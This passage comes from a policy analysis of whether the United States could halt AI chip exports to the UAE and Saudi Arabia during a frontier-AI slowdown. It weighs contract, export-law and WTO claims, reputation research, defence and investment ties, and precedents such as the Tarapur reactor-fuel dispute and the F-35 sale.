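American export law used to protect some buyers who had already signed contracts. In 1985, after agricultural and industrial exporters had lost sales to sudden embargoes, Congress added a "contract sanctity" provision to the Export Administration Act. The president generally could not use a new foreign policy export control to stop deliveries under existing licences or under contracts signed before he had notified Congress. He could override this protection only by certifying that a breach of the peace posed a serious and direct threat to American strategic interests.

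That provision might have helped the Gulf states, because BIS imposes its main chip controls for reasons of regional stability, which it has traditionally counted as a foreign policy reason. G42 could then have signed a very large order with Nvidia as insurance against a slowdown. But the provision never protected contracts from controls imposed for national security, and a president who thought frontier AI dangerous could have cited national security instead.

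The 1985 protection has no general counterpart today. The old law lapsed for good in 2001, and Congress repealed most of it with the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. When BIS tightens a rule, it often includes a clause that lets goods already in transit reach the buyer. Such clauses do not normally cover chips that have been ordered but not yet shipped, so a five-year purchase plan like Humain's would have no protection beyond the shipments already in transit.

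### Who could sue, and for what

A Gulf company would bring its first claim against its supplier. If Nvidia stopped delivering to G42 because BIS had forbidden it, G42 could bring a claim under their contract, whose terms the companies have not published. Suppliers of controlled technology commonly make delivery conditional on export permission and include a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control, such as a government ban, prevent it from performing.

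The general law would probably protect the seller even without such clauses. The commercial code that nearly every American state has adopted usually excuses a seller that fails to deliver because it is complying in good faith with a government order. Saudi Arabia has joined the UN convention on international sales, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Joins UN CISG Agreement*. The United States is also a member, so the convention could govern a sale from Nvidia to Humain unless the two companies excluded it, as companies often do. It excuses a seller from damages if an obstacle beyond its control prevents delivery and the seller could not reasonably have foreseen or overcome that obstacle.

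The foreseeability condition gives a Gulf buyer its best argument, because everyone in this trade knows that BIS can refuse or revoke a licence. A supplier that promised delivery even if BIS blocked the export, or that guaranteed it would obtain the licence, might have accepted that risk and would then owe damages. Nvidia's lawyers are unlikely to have allowed such a promise. A Gulf company could probably recover its payments for undelivered chips, but not the profits it lost while its data center stood empty. It would recover nothing from the US government, which was not a party to the sale.

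The United States does not appear to have an investment treaty in force with either the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so a Gulf investor probably could not rely on one instead. Such treaties often let a foreign company take a government to international arbitration if the government seizes the company's investment or treats it unfairly. The United States has only looser framework agreements with the two countries, which set up regular talks on trade and investment but do not give companies a right to sue.

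The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain, and its trade agreement with Oman includes similar protections. An Emirati fund could try to invest through a Bahraini company, but the United States can refuse protection to companies that outsiders control and that do no substantial business in Bahrain. Even then, the treaty would protect an investment inside the United States, such as a share of an American data center, but not a contract for chips in Abu Dhabi. Owners from elsewhere in the Gulf have no direct treaty protection for their American data centers, though they could still go to American courts, where they would face the same difficulties as an American owner.

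The two Gulf governments, unlike their companies, could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), to which they and the United States belong. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods, forbids members to restrict exports through bans or licences. A halt in chip sales would appear to break that rule. The present licence requirement appears to break it too, but neither Gulf state seems to have challenged it since the United States imposed it in 2023.

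The United States would answer with Article XXI, which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The exception covers only certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Successive American administrations have said that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed. In 2022 one ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no such emergency. A panel might likewise doubt that concern about frontier AI amounted to an emergency between states.

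GATT also has an exception for measures necessary to protect human life, which may suit a slowdown better. A country relying on it must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. The United States would have a stronger defence if it limited AI both at home and abroad than if it cut off exports to the Gulf while American data centers continued as before. Limits that applied only to training or to construction inside the United States would probably not count as export restrictions.

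A Gulf government such as the UAE could bring a credible WTO complaint and perhaps win, but it would have trouble enforcing the ruling and might receive no chips. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so the losing country can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, as the United States did over steel. China's December 2022 complaint about American chip controls has not led to a ruling. The WTO can authorise a country to retaliate against a continuing violation, but it does not award damages for past losses.

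### How much the legal form matters to a partner

A slowdown could still look like a broken promise even though these claims are weak. Even binding international agreements seldom reach a court, and governments keep them largely because they want others to cooperate in return and to trust them later. Bradley and colleagues argue that non-binding agreements often work in much the same way because the same informal pressures support them. The UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba, called the AI partnership a "landmark agreement", and its lack of a clause on entry into force would probably not lessen his disappointment at a slowdown.

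The legal form still somewhat affects expectations. Hathaway writes in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that one reason to prefer a binding agreement is that breaking it may damage a country's reputation and bring reciprocal penalties, even when no court can enforce it. Governments may also use a binding agreement to signal how seriously they take a commitment. If the Gulf states accepted looser promises, they accepted a greater risk that a later president would change course, and other countries could reasonably judge that reversal less harshly.

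The Gulf governments have already seen a new president abandon his predecessor's non-binding agreement. In 2018, seven years before the Gulf AI agreements, Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which American officials had always described as a set of political commitments. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had disliked the agreement, publicly welcomed his decision. European governments criticised it, and Iran accused the United States of violating its obligations. The agreement's non-binding form had made it easier for Trump to leave but did not prevent that accusation.

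## The political, military and financial costs of going back on the agreements

When Trump left the nuclear agreement, Iran had little to withhold from the United States in return. The Gulf states have more to withhold because they host American forces, buy American weapons and own shares in American AI companies. A president who stopped chip exports to them would have to consider how they might respond, even if no court would hear their complaint.

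### How a promise can constrain without law

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a promise or threat believable. He can tie his hands by creating a penalty that he suffers only if he backs out later. He usually does this by committing himself in public, so that voters at home would punish a retreat. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. He can instead sink costs by spending at the start, for example on mobilising troops. The spending shows that he cares, but he can't recover it whatever he does next, so it gives him no extra reason to keep his word. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

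The US government has spent almost nothing on the Gulf's data centers, because the Gulf states and the companies are paying for them. Its public support for the agreements makes them a little harder to abandon. Trump attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus and the State Department called its commitments "ironclad", so a reversal would embarrass the officials involved. But most American voters have probably never heard of either promise, so they wouldn't notice a reversal or punish the government for it. American chipmakers and cloud companies with business in the Gulf would notice.

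The Emiratis have already committed much more. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, thousands of workers have been building Stargate UAE, and the country's air force has fought alongside the American one. These commitments show how much the UAE wants the partnership, but they don't make leaving more damaging for the United States, except by giving the Emiratis a stronger grievance.

Because the agreements are informal, Washington has also staked less of its reputation on them than it would have on treaties. Lipson (1991) argued in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that governments sign treaties to make their promises more believable by putting the nation's reputation behind them. They choose informal agreements to avoid such a visible pledge and a fight over ratification, to move quickly, and to stay free to change or renounce the terms. Informal agreements can still be important,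 and one ended the Cuban missile crisis, but in Lipson's account outsiders find the promises harder to see and easier to interpret in different ways. The same would be true of any unpublished terms of the UAE framework.

### Whether one broken promise damages the others

A cutoff might also lead other countries to doubt other American promises. Foreign lenders have few ways to force a government to repay, and the political scientist Michael Tomz, who studied three centuries of government borrowing, concluded that governments repay largely because they care about their reputation with investors. That reputation changes when a government does something its lenders did not expect. By this logic, a chip cutoff would damage the United States' reputation less if its partners had already allowed for one, and the Gulf states know that BIS can withdraw its permission.

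Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics*, concluded that a nation's reputation is "not worth fighting for". He argued that when an adversary backs down, leaders usually attribute this to the circumstances of that crisis and do not expect the adversary to back down again. Daryl Press, another political scientist, studied European politics in the 1930s and the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers used an opponent's record of backing down to predict what it would do next. Power and interests explained their decisions better.

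Tomz's account of debts and Mercer and Press's account of wars could both be right. Mercer and Press studied reputation for resolve, meaning willingness to risk war, and a government could lose that while keeping its reputation as a borrower. The chip agreements look more like borrowing, because the same buyers return to the same supplier year after year and can remember how it treated them.

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) argues that critics dismissed reputation too quickly, even where war is concerned. A country's past conduct shapes what others believe about its interests, the paper argues, so a leader who talks only about an opponent's interests may already have taken that opponent's record into account. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over colonial questions.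 In the paper's statistical tests, countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges, even after a change of leader. The evidence that this carried over from one kind of issue to another was weaker. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of newer books, also sees a step towards agreement that reputation matters.

Breaking a promise to supply chips would therefore probably do the most damage to the credibility of other American promises about technology. Members of Pax Silica would have reason to worry about their own supply of American chips, but the breach would be much weaker evidence about whether American forces would defend Japan.

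Mercer's theory is less reassuring for Washington about how the Gulf states themselves would react, because he thinks people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character. Emirati officials who lost their chips might conclude that Americans are unreliable, even if a neutral observer thought any government with the same fears about AI would have done the same.

### Whether new evidence would excuse a reversal

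A president who slowed AI down would presumably say he had learned something new about its dangers. Experiments on American voters suggest that this kind of explanation works. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters punish leaders who make threats and then back down. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) then tested whether new information would soften the punishment.

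*Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, reports a survey in which people read about a foreign country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to use force but backed down after receiving new information that a war was not in America's interest, and military experts agreed with him. The president's approval was 33% in the first version and 39% in the second. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the president who explained himself did no worse than one who had never made the threat.

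Levy and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 2,226 people recruited online in 2014. When the president promised to stay out and did so, 51% approved. Only 29% approved when he threatened force and backed down without explanation, but 65% approved when he backed down citing new information. A president who promised to stay out and then went to war had an approval rating 12 points lower than one who threatened force and used it. When he cited new information, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant two points.

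In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the effects of the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each helped the president, and the intelligence helped slightly more. This matters for AI because a president could produce evidence of a dangerous incident much more easily than he could get AI experts to agree about it.

Voters of both parties might accept a president's claim that going back on the agreements served America's interest. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the damage by saying that they had acted in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this from Trump.

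Voters may not care much about consistency. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, a replication of work by Levy and colleagues, suggests that scholars may have overstated its importance, or that it matters only in some periods and contexts. In *Promises or Policies?*, the experiment closest to the chip agreements, Chaudoin (2014) told people that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little, and only people with no opinion on trade cared much about the broken promise. If AI policy works the same way, Americans with firm views on AI would judge a slowdown mostly on whether they wanted one.

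None of these experiments included the people to whom the promise was made. Emirati leaders would lose chips they had planned around, and they may judge the danger differently from the president. They would be more likely to accept his explanation if he showed them the evidence before announcing the cutoff, and the relationship between the two countries' security services should make that possible.

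### What the defence ties promise

The United States has no known ratified mutual-defence treaty with either Gulf state. When President Biden made the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a title that only India shares, the two governments said the designation would allow closer cooperation through joint training and military exercises. They did not say that either country would defend the other.

Trump and the Saudi crown prince signed a Strategic Defense Agreement in November 2025. According to the White House's fact sheet, the agreement makes it easier for American defense companies to operate in the kingdom and secures Saudi money to help cover American costs. The fact sheet says the agreement strengthens deterrence but mentions no duty to fight. Saudi Arabia is also a Major Non-NATO Ally, a status that gives it easier access to American military equipment and research but no security guarantee.

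Trump had gone further for Qatar. In October 2025, after Israel bombed Qatar's capital, he signed an executive order under which the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American peace and security. A later president can revoke the order, but it is clearer than any commitment the UAE or Saudi Arabia is known to have received.

Washington's promises to protect both countries thus have much the same weakness as its promises of chips, because both are informal. If one promise failed, a government that relies on several might doubt the rest, even though research on reputation suggests that outsiders would not.

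The Gulf states could retaliate through the American military bases on their territory. EnterpriseAM reports that these bases have become more important since the Iran war began, and lists their future among the issues surrounding G42's chip access. But a country under missile attack is unlikely to expel the forces that help defend it, and both states rely heavily on American air-defence systems. They might instead refuse permission for a particular mission or buy their next weapons elsewhere. Either would hurt Washington, but neither seems likely to stop a president from limiting a technology he considers dangerous.

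### The war with Iran and the chips

The UAE first lobbied Washington against starting the war. It changed its position after bearing the brunt of Iran's retaliatory drone attacks, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. It then carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran in coordination with the United States and Israel, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. An American official told the Journal that the UAE's decision to fight had shown the White House it was a reliable ally. At a Group of Seven summit in France, Trump called the Emirati president "a warrior".

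The US was more receptive than before when the Emiratis asked for better export status during the war. The Journal presented the July 2026 rule as rewarding military help with chips. BIS was slightly more careful, citing the war as a reason for raising the UAE's general export status but linking the chip approvals to the May 2025 framework.

This distinction would help a president who wanted to withhold chips without seeming ungrateful, because he could leave the UAE in Country Group A:5 and change only the list of approved chip buyers. The Emiratis might not accept the distinction, because they had asked for both measures and received them on the same day.

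The chips reward the UAE for airstrikes it has already flown, so it also can't cancel its side of the exchange if the US stops supplying chips. It can only be less helpful next time. A president who expected to need the Emirati air force again would have more reason to keep the chips coming than one who had made peace with Iran.

Iranian attacks hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE in March 2026 and damaged two of its data center zones there. EnterpriseAM reports that AWS said in September it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its UAE zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain because it provided intelligence to the US military.

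The attacks mean that the Gulf states now run a military risk by hosting American computers. They could argue that Washington owes them something for it, including protection and replacements for damaged equipment. A slowdown that stopped all chip exports would prevent a bombed data center from replacing its lost chips, which would look especially harsh. Washington could avoid that by letting damaged sites restore their previous capacity, which would weaken the slowdown only slightly.

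Emirati state companies would suffer more from a strike than Amazon, which can move its customers' work to data centers elsewhere. Jesse Marks of Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM that a government running its own systems for public services or banking can't move them as easily. A government could keep servers abroad under its own laws, an arrangement called a digital embassy, but no Gulf state has one yet.

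An American president could also cite the risk of attack as a reason to send fewer chips. June Park, of Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that the industry could reasonably debate whether a site's exposure to attack should affect its access to chips. The risk has not deterred builders so far. The Middle East had about 1 GW of data center capacity in late 2026, with another 2.2 GW under construction, according to figures from the property company JLL cited by EnterpriseAM.

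### Gulf money in American AI

Abu Dhabi's MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. Anthropic's other known investors include Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and investment vehicles linked to the Emirati companies Mubadala and IHC. Kingdom Holding, the investment company of Saudi Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, has invested in xAI.

The size of most of these stakes is unclear. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it did not say how much Gulf investors owned, because none of them held the 5% that requires disclosure. Existing investors expected the company to be worth $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. At the top of that range, a stake just below 5% would be worth almost $88 billion, though the actual stakes may be much smaller.

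Gulf investors can't do much to punish Washington with these shares. They have already paid for them and can't make the companies refund them. They could sell, probably at a loss if the slowdown had scared other investors, or refuse to join the next funding round. That refusal would matter less to a company that could raise money on the stock market.

The $1.4 trillion Emirati pledge and the Saudi pledge of almost $1 trillion may give the two states less leverage than their size suggests. A threat to withhold the money matters only to the extent that they would really have spent it, and neither has published a binding schedule. Their existing American assets are also subject to American law. Core42, for example, can't move its New York data center to Abu Dhabi in response. Its investment gives the UAE local allies who want the site to grow, but also an asset it could lose in a dispute.

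EnterpriseAM suggests another source of influence. G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake, both with good access to Washington, and AI companies are largely responsible for keeping the US stock market up. An administration might well hesitate to upset these shareholders or the market. But American shareholders would resist a slowdown even if the Gulf agreements had never existed. Breaking a promise to the UAE would mainly add the loss of the Gulf's future investment and goodwill, which is much smaller than the losses that limits on AI would cause at home.

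### Whether China could replace American chips

The US government defended the agreements partly by arguing that the Gulf states would otherwise build on Huawei's technology. If that were a realistic alternative, the United States would lose a market and some influence through a cutoff without doing much to slow AI in the Gulf.

The Gulf states do not yet have a good alternative to Nvidia's chips for training frontier models. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that AMD's and Qualcomm's AI chips need the same American approvals. Chinese supply is also limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. Huawei has presumably increased its output since then, but Stargate UAE alone would need about 514,000 Nvidia chips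 at full size, or a larger number of Huawei's weaker chips to provide the same computing power.

Switching would have legal risks too. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. If G42 bought them, it would also give Washington a reason to deny it American chips after the slowdown ended.

China is a more credible supplier of ordinary cloud services and of chips for running existing models. Huawei Cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute told The National that the UAE government had kept its highest-level technology partnerships for American companies, but that Chinese firms still had "very compelling offerings". Abu Dhabi's largest sovereign wealth fund, ADIA, and another of its funds, Mubadala, still invest in China, according to Park.

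The threat to turn to China would therefore be more credible under a long, total ban on chip exports than under a limit on training. A Gulf state that could still buy American chips for its banks and ministries would have little reason to replace them with worse ones. Even under a total ban, the UAE would need years to rebuild on Chinese hardware. The threat could still sway an American president, because his advisers have long warned that the Gulf might choose Huawei.

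### Opposition in Washington and World Liberty Financial

Some American politicians would welcome a chance to go back on the agreements. Hours before the governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus, Chuck Schumer wrote that such deals "could undermine building the AI future in America". Lutnick replied that the United States would authorise advanced data centers abroad only if Washington approved their operators. David Sacks was "genuinely perplexed" that anyone who called himself a China hawk could object. Many China hawks did object, and after the July 2026 rule they again warned that the shipments could hurt the United States in its AI race with China.

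Fearon's theory helps explain why this opposition weakens the commitment. A leader ties his hands when people at home will punish him for backing out. A president who backed out of the Gulf chip agreements would still suffer politically for angering Nvidia, Microsoft and their allies, but he would gain support in Congress from Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and the Republican hawks who distrust the Gulf's ties to China.

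The critics can also point to the business dealings between Sheikh Tahnoon and Trump's family. Tahnoon and others bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million through an Abu Dhabi company called Aryam Investment 1. In financial disclosures released in June 2026, Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale, one of the largest parts of his 2025 income.

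Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, told a House hearing in July that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and no public evidence shows that Trump approved chips in return for the investment. The UAE had been seeking chips since the Biden administration, and its part in the war is enough to explain its improved status in 2026. But the president had a large financial tie to the man who controls G42 while his administration was deciding how many chips G42 could buy, which is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense even if it changed no decision.

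If a later president stopped supplying G42 and said the original decision was tainted, other governments could attribute the reversal to an unusual scandal. They would then have less reason to fear for their own agreements. Emirati leaders, who say they earned their status by fighting Iran, would probably resent this explanation more than one based on the dangers of AI.

### Whether a successor would feel bound

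Presidents sometimes keep informal promises they dislike. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the Senate never ratified it. Lipson records Ronald Reagan saying that the treaty "simply legitimizes an arms race". Yet in 1982 Reagan declared that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviets did the same. He repeated the pledge in 1985 while accusing them of violations, and abandoned the treaty's limits the next year.

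Reagan kept the promise as long as he thought the United States was getting something in return. A new president would probably treat the Gulf agreements much the same way, asking whether the United States still needed the bases, the investment and Emirati help against Iran. If it did, the Gulf states' complaint would carry more weight, and the president might look for a form of slowdown that still allowed some chip exports to the Gulf.

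A Democratic successor could not dismiss the whole relationship as a Trump family affair, because Biden named the UAE a major defence partner and his administration approved Microsoft's first exports of advanced chips to the country. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute expects cooperation to survive a change of political control because American cloud companies and the Gulf have become dependent on each other. He told EnterpriseAM that he found a "full 180-degree reversal" hard to imagine.

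He was talking about ordinary politics, in which a new administration has little to gain by stopping sales that make money for American companies. A president who had concluded that frontier AI was dangerous would already have decided to accept large losses at Nvidia and Microsoft, so the additional loss of Emirati goodwill seems unlikely to stop him. The promise could more easily deter a president who was unsure about the danger, or who could get most of what he wanted by limiting AI at home and leaving the Gulf's chips alone.

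## Earlier cases in which the United States held back promised supplies

Partners have only sometimes accused the United States of breaking its word when it held back supplies they expected. Many Indians did in the late 1970s, when Congress put new conditions on reactor fuel that Washington had agreed to sell until 1993. The UAE did not in 2021, when its purchase of F-35 fighter jets stalled over American worries about China. European and Japanese gas buyers stayed fairly calm in 2024, when the Biden administration stopped approving new gas exports to them.

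### Reactor fuel for Tarapur

The Tarapur agreement was a much firmer promise than any the Gulf states are known to have. In 1963 the United States agreed to help India build a 380 MW nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, with two American reactors and an American loan of up to $80 million. The reactors needed enriched uranium, which India did not produce. The agreement, printed in the US Congress's *International Agreements for Cooperation*, committed the US Atomic Energy Commission to sell India "all requirements" of this fuel for 30 years, up to a fixed ceiling.

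This was a binding executive agreement that the commission negotiated under the Atomic Energy Act and submitted to Congress. Its main clause uses "will sell" rather than "shall sell", so lawyers cannot tell from the verb alone whether a document is binding when it also sets a quantity, a term and a procedure for entry into force. In one article, American officials reserved the right to apply US licensing law to equipment for the station but expressly excluded the fuel.

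In return, India agreed to run Tarapur only on American fuel, to admit inspectors and to use what it received for peaceful purposes. It also had the agreement state that it accepted controls on the equipment because the station would use only American fuel. This clause gave some support to India's later argument that its obligations would lapse if the fuel stopped.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian research reactor that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur, but the explosion alarmed Congress, which passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. President Jimmy Carter signed it on March 10, 1978. The act required countries without recognised nuclear weapons to open all their peaceful nuclear facilities to international inspection before they could receive American fuel. India allowed inspections at Tarapur but not at plants it had developed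 itself, and said it would accept them everywhere only when the nuclear powers did too.

Congress applied the new condition to fuel the United States had already promised, but allowed a grace period. The condition covered licence applications filed more than 18 months after the Act, and earlier applications if the first shipment would occur at least 24 months after the Act.

Shipments were already late by then. Thirteen days after Carter signed the Act, Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Lok Sabha (1978), the lower house of India's parliament, that 7.6 tonnes of uranium due the previous September had not arrived and that Tarapur had had to reduce its output. Vasant Sathe, a member of the house, urged him to treat the agreement as broken and buy fuel elsewhere. Desai declined. "They have not yet refused," he said. "The supply is only delayed." He also defended Washington's right to follow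 its own licensing procedure, but added that an outright refusal would free India to do as it liked, including reprocessing the used fuel.

Desai had good reason to call the stoppage a delay, because he still hoped to get the uranium. The Emiratis had a similar reason to keep quiet when their chip licences stalled in 2025. Their silence did not show that they would stay quiet if the United States refused the licences, and Desai had told parliament that he would not stay quiet after a refusal.

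Other Indians were less patient. *Breach of an agreement*, an editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, conceded that the United States had not formally broken its promise, but argued that the Act had "in effect abrogated" the 1963 agreement and the 1966 fuel contract by adding a condition to both. American officials had prepared for such complaints. In a letter about a freedom-of-information request, Carr (1979) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission named a State Department document that covered "Potential Assertions of Breach by India".

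When Desai visited Washington in June 1978, Carter pledged to make "every effort consistent with American law" to keep the fuel coming, according to ThePrint. Judging by what he did later, Carter was sincere, but American law had changed three months earlier and he could not reverse the change.

### The decision of 1980

India's agent applied for two more shipments, about 38 tons in all, within the 18 months. American officials took so long to process the applications that the 24-month date passed before any of this fuel left the country. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licensed nuclear exports, concluded that the new condition therefore applied and that it could not approve the shipments. The State Department disagreed, because India had filed in time and American officials had caused the delay.

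Congress had given India a two-year grace period, but the American government used up much of that time itself, which makes such periods less reassuring to partners. Any grace period for chip orders in a slowdown would protect Gulf buyers only if BIS decided their applications before it ended.

Carter overruled the commission in June 1980, and his deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, defended the decision in hearings before the U.S. Senate (1980). Christopher said that India considered itself bound by the 1963 agreement only as long as the United States supplied the fuel. If Washington refused, India might end inspections at Tarapur and reprocess the used fuel, which contained more than 1,000 kg of plutonium. The Soviet Union had already offered to supply the station. Christopher also argued that a default would hurt America's reputation as a reliable supplier when more countries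 were looking for alternatives to oil.

Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the senators that India was using the plutonium as "a kind of hostage". He said the United States could keep supplying fuel until 1993 and India would then claim to be free of its obligations anyway. Senator John Glenn, who had worked on the 1978 Act, warned that if the United States shipped fuel to India, it would find it extremely difficult to refuse anyone else.

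Glenn's objection would apply to an AI slowdown too. A president who exempted the Gulf states to protect America's reputation as a supplier would have to explain to every other buyer why they did not get an exemption too. In 1980 Christopher could answer that only these two shipments fell within the grace period, but an open-ended exemption for the UAE would be harder to defend.

Congress could still have stopped the fuel shipments if both houses had voted against them. The House did, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let them go ahead. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* records Christopher calling the vote "a tight squeak". He told the Indians that Washington would send the second shipment only when they needed it. In October, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie discussed the fuel with the Indian foreign minister, Narasimha Rao, and reported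 in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* that he had asked for a judgment on when India would really need the second shipment.

India had therefore won the argument but still could not count on the fuel. The dispute had also come to involve more than electricity. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, written before Congress passed the 1978 Act, records a warning that refusing a licence could cause blackouts in Gujarat and give Desai's opponents an issue against him. By 1980 State Department officials thought many Indians saw Tarapur as a test of whether the United States wanted good relations at all.

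### The French solution and what it left behind

President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi settled the fuel dispute in July 1982 by agreeing that France would supply the uranium instead. The 1963 agreement otherwise stayed in force, and inspections at Tarapur continued. The arrangement let the United States avoid a duty that its own law now made very hard to fulfill, while India kept its power station running. France supplied the fuel until the agreement expired in 1993, and China and Russia supplied it later.

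The two governments did not settle whether India could reprocess the used fuel without American consent. An American legal brief from about 1984, the Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, argued that India had no such right and was in breach because it had announced that it would drop its obligations in 1993. Each side could now accuse the other of breach. A slowdown might lead to similar accusations, with the Emiratis complaining about withheld chips and the Americans about late investments or contacts with China.

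The quarrel made India a more demanding customer but did not drive it away permanently. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* recounts that the two countries completed the text of a new nuclear cooperation agreement in 2007. India insisted on protection against another cutoff, and the United States agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve and to help find other suppliers if deliveries stopped. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), a commentary on the next stage of the deal, complained that Washington had kept the right to suspend cooperation and recalled that it had once left Tarapur "high and dry".

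A Gulf government whose chip supply was cut off might seek similar protection when supply resumed, perhaps by stockpiling chips or demanding a binding agreement. The July 2026 rule already lets approved Emirati buyers build up a reserve.

### How Europe and Japan reacted to the 1978 Act

Richer allies got better terms than India. The Act also told the president to renegotiate existing nuclear agreements, mainly to give Washington more say over the reprocessing of American fuel. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, had an agreement that ran until the end of 1995, and European governments objected to reopening it early. The United States suspended fuel exports to them for a few months in 1978 until Euratom agreed to talk. Presidents then exempted Euratom from the new requirement every year until a replacement agreement took effect in 1996.

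Japan had bargained with the Carter administration in 1977 for permission to reprocess American fuel at its new Tokai plant. It too had to renegotiate, but it kept receiving fuel, and an agreement that took effect in 1988 gave it long-term consent to reprocess.

Both had more bargaining power than India because they bought far more fuel and were close allies. The Europeans were also building their own enrichment plants through Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, and the French-led Eurodif. They had begun before the Act, and gained another reason to build in 1974, when the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders for lack of capacity. The Act therefore explains only part of Europe's move away from American uranium. State Department officials still worried about its effect, and warned in a fact sheet for U.S. Senate hearings that a cutoff at Tarapur could strengthen the view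 in many countries that the United States was an unreliable supplier.

The lesson for chips is that Washington's partners would watch who received exemptions during a slowdown. If Japan and the Netherlands kept their access because they make equipment the chip industry needs, the UAE would have a much stronger complaint than if everyone lost access together.

### The F-35 sale to the UAE

Like the chip agreements, the F-35 dispute involved the UAE and American worries about China. The Trump administration approved the sale after the UAE established relations with Israel in 2020. The package was worth about $23 billion and included up to 50 F-35s, 18 drones and $10 billion of munitions. The UAE Embassy's *Statement on Letters of Agreement for UAE Defense Package* (2021) indicates that the governments completed the paperwork on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term. Press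 reports cited in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Still Seeks Major UAE Arms Sale* put the signing the next morning, just before Biden's inauguration.

The US and UAE governments used letters of offer and acceptance, the contracts through which Washington sells weapons to other states. These letters set out costs, technical specifications and expected delivery dates, so they were far more precise than the UAE framework on AI. But their standard terms let the United States cancel or suspend a sale before delivery if its national interest requires this, which left Washington almost as free as it is with chip licences.

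Biden's administration put the sale under review within days of taking office. In April 2021 the State Department confirmed that the sale would proceed, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE and the F-35*. But that month a department spokesperson told *Arms Control Today* that officials were still working towards "mutual understandings" with the UAE.

Much of the difficulty concerned China. BusinessLive's *UAE suspends talks on fighter jets purchase in $23bn weapons deal* (2021) mentions American concern about the UAE's use of Huawei's 5G technology. Washington also objected to a Chinese facility that it believed to be military, which was under construction at a port in Abu Dhabi. The UAE stopped the work, as the Emirati diplomat Anwar Gargash acknowledged in Dawn's *UAE suspends talks with US on purchase of F-35 planes, drones* (2021), but the terms of the sale remained unsettled.

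On December 14, 2021, the UAE said it was suspending the F-35 talks. An Emirati official quoted in TWZ's *UAE F-35 Stealth Fighter Deal Hangs By A Thread* cited technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and a cost-benefit analysis. Overt Defense's *US Still Willing To Go Forwards With UAE F-35 Sale* (2021) reports that the UAE had withdrawn its letters, and that American officials said the Emiratis considered the security requirements too onerous and even a threat to their sovereignty.

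The United States had attached conditions to the jets that the UAE would not accept, and the UAE stopped the talks. Because the Americans had never refused to deliver, it would have been awkward to accuse them of breaking a promise, and the Emirati official did not. He called the United States the UAE's "preferred provider" of advanced weapons and said the talks might resume. An administration could try something similar with chips by offering to keep supplying them under limits on training that G42 might reject.

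The UAE had an alternative in the French Rafale, a capable fighter that lacks the F-35's stealth. Less than two weeks earlier, it had ordered 80 Rafales for $16 billion. The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) interpreted the order as an attempt to make Washington drop its remaining conditions. The order may also have been an ordinary replacement for the UAE's older French Mirages, as TWZ suggests.

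### Whether defence ties suffered

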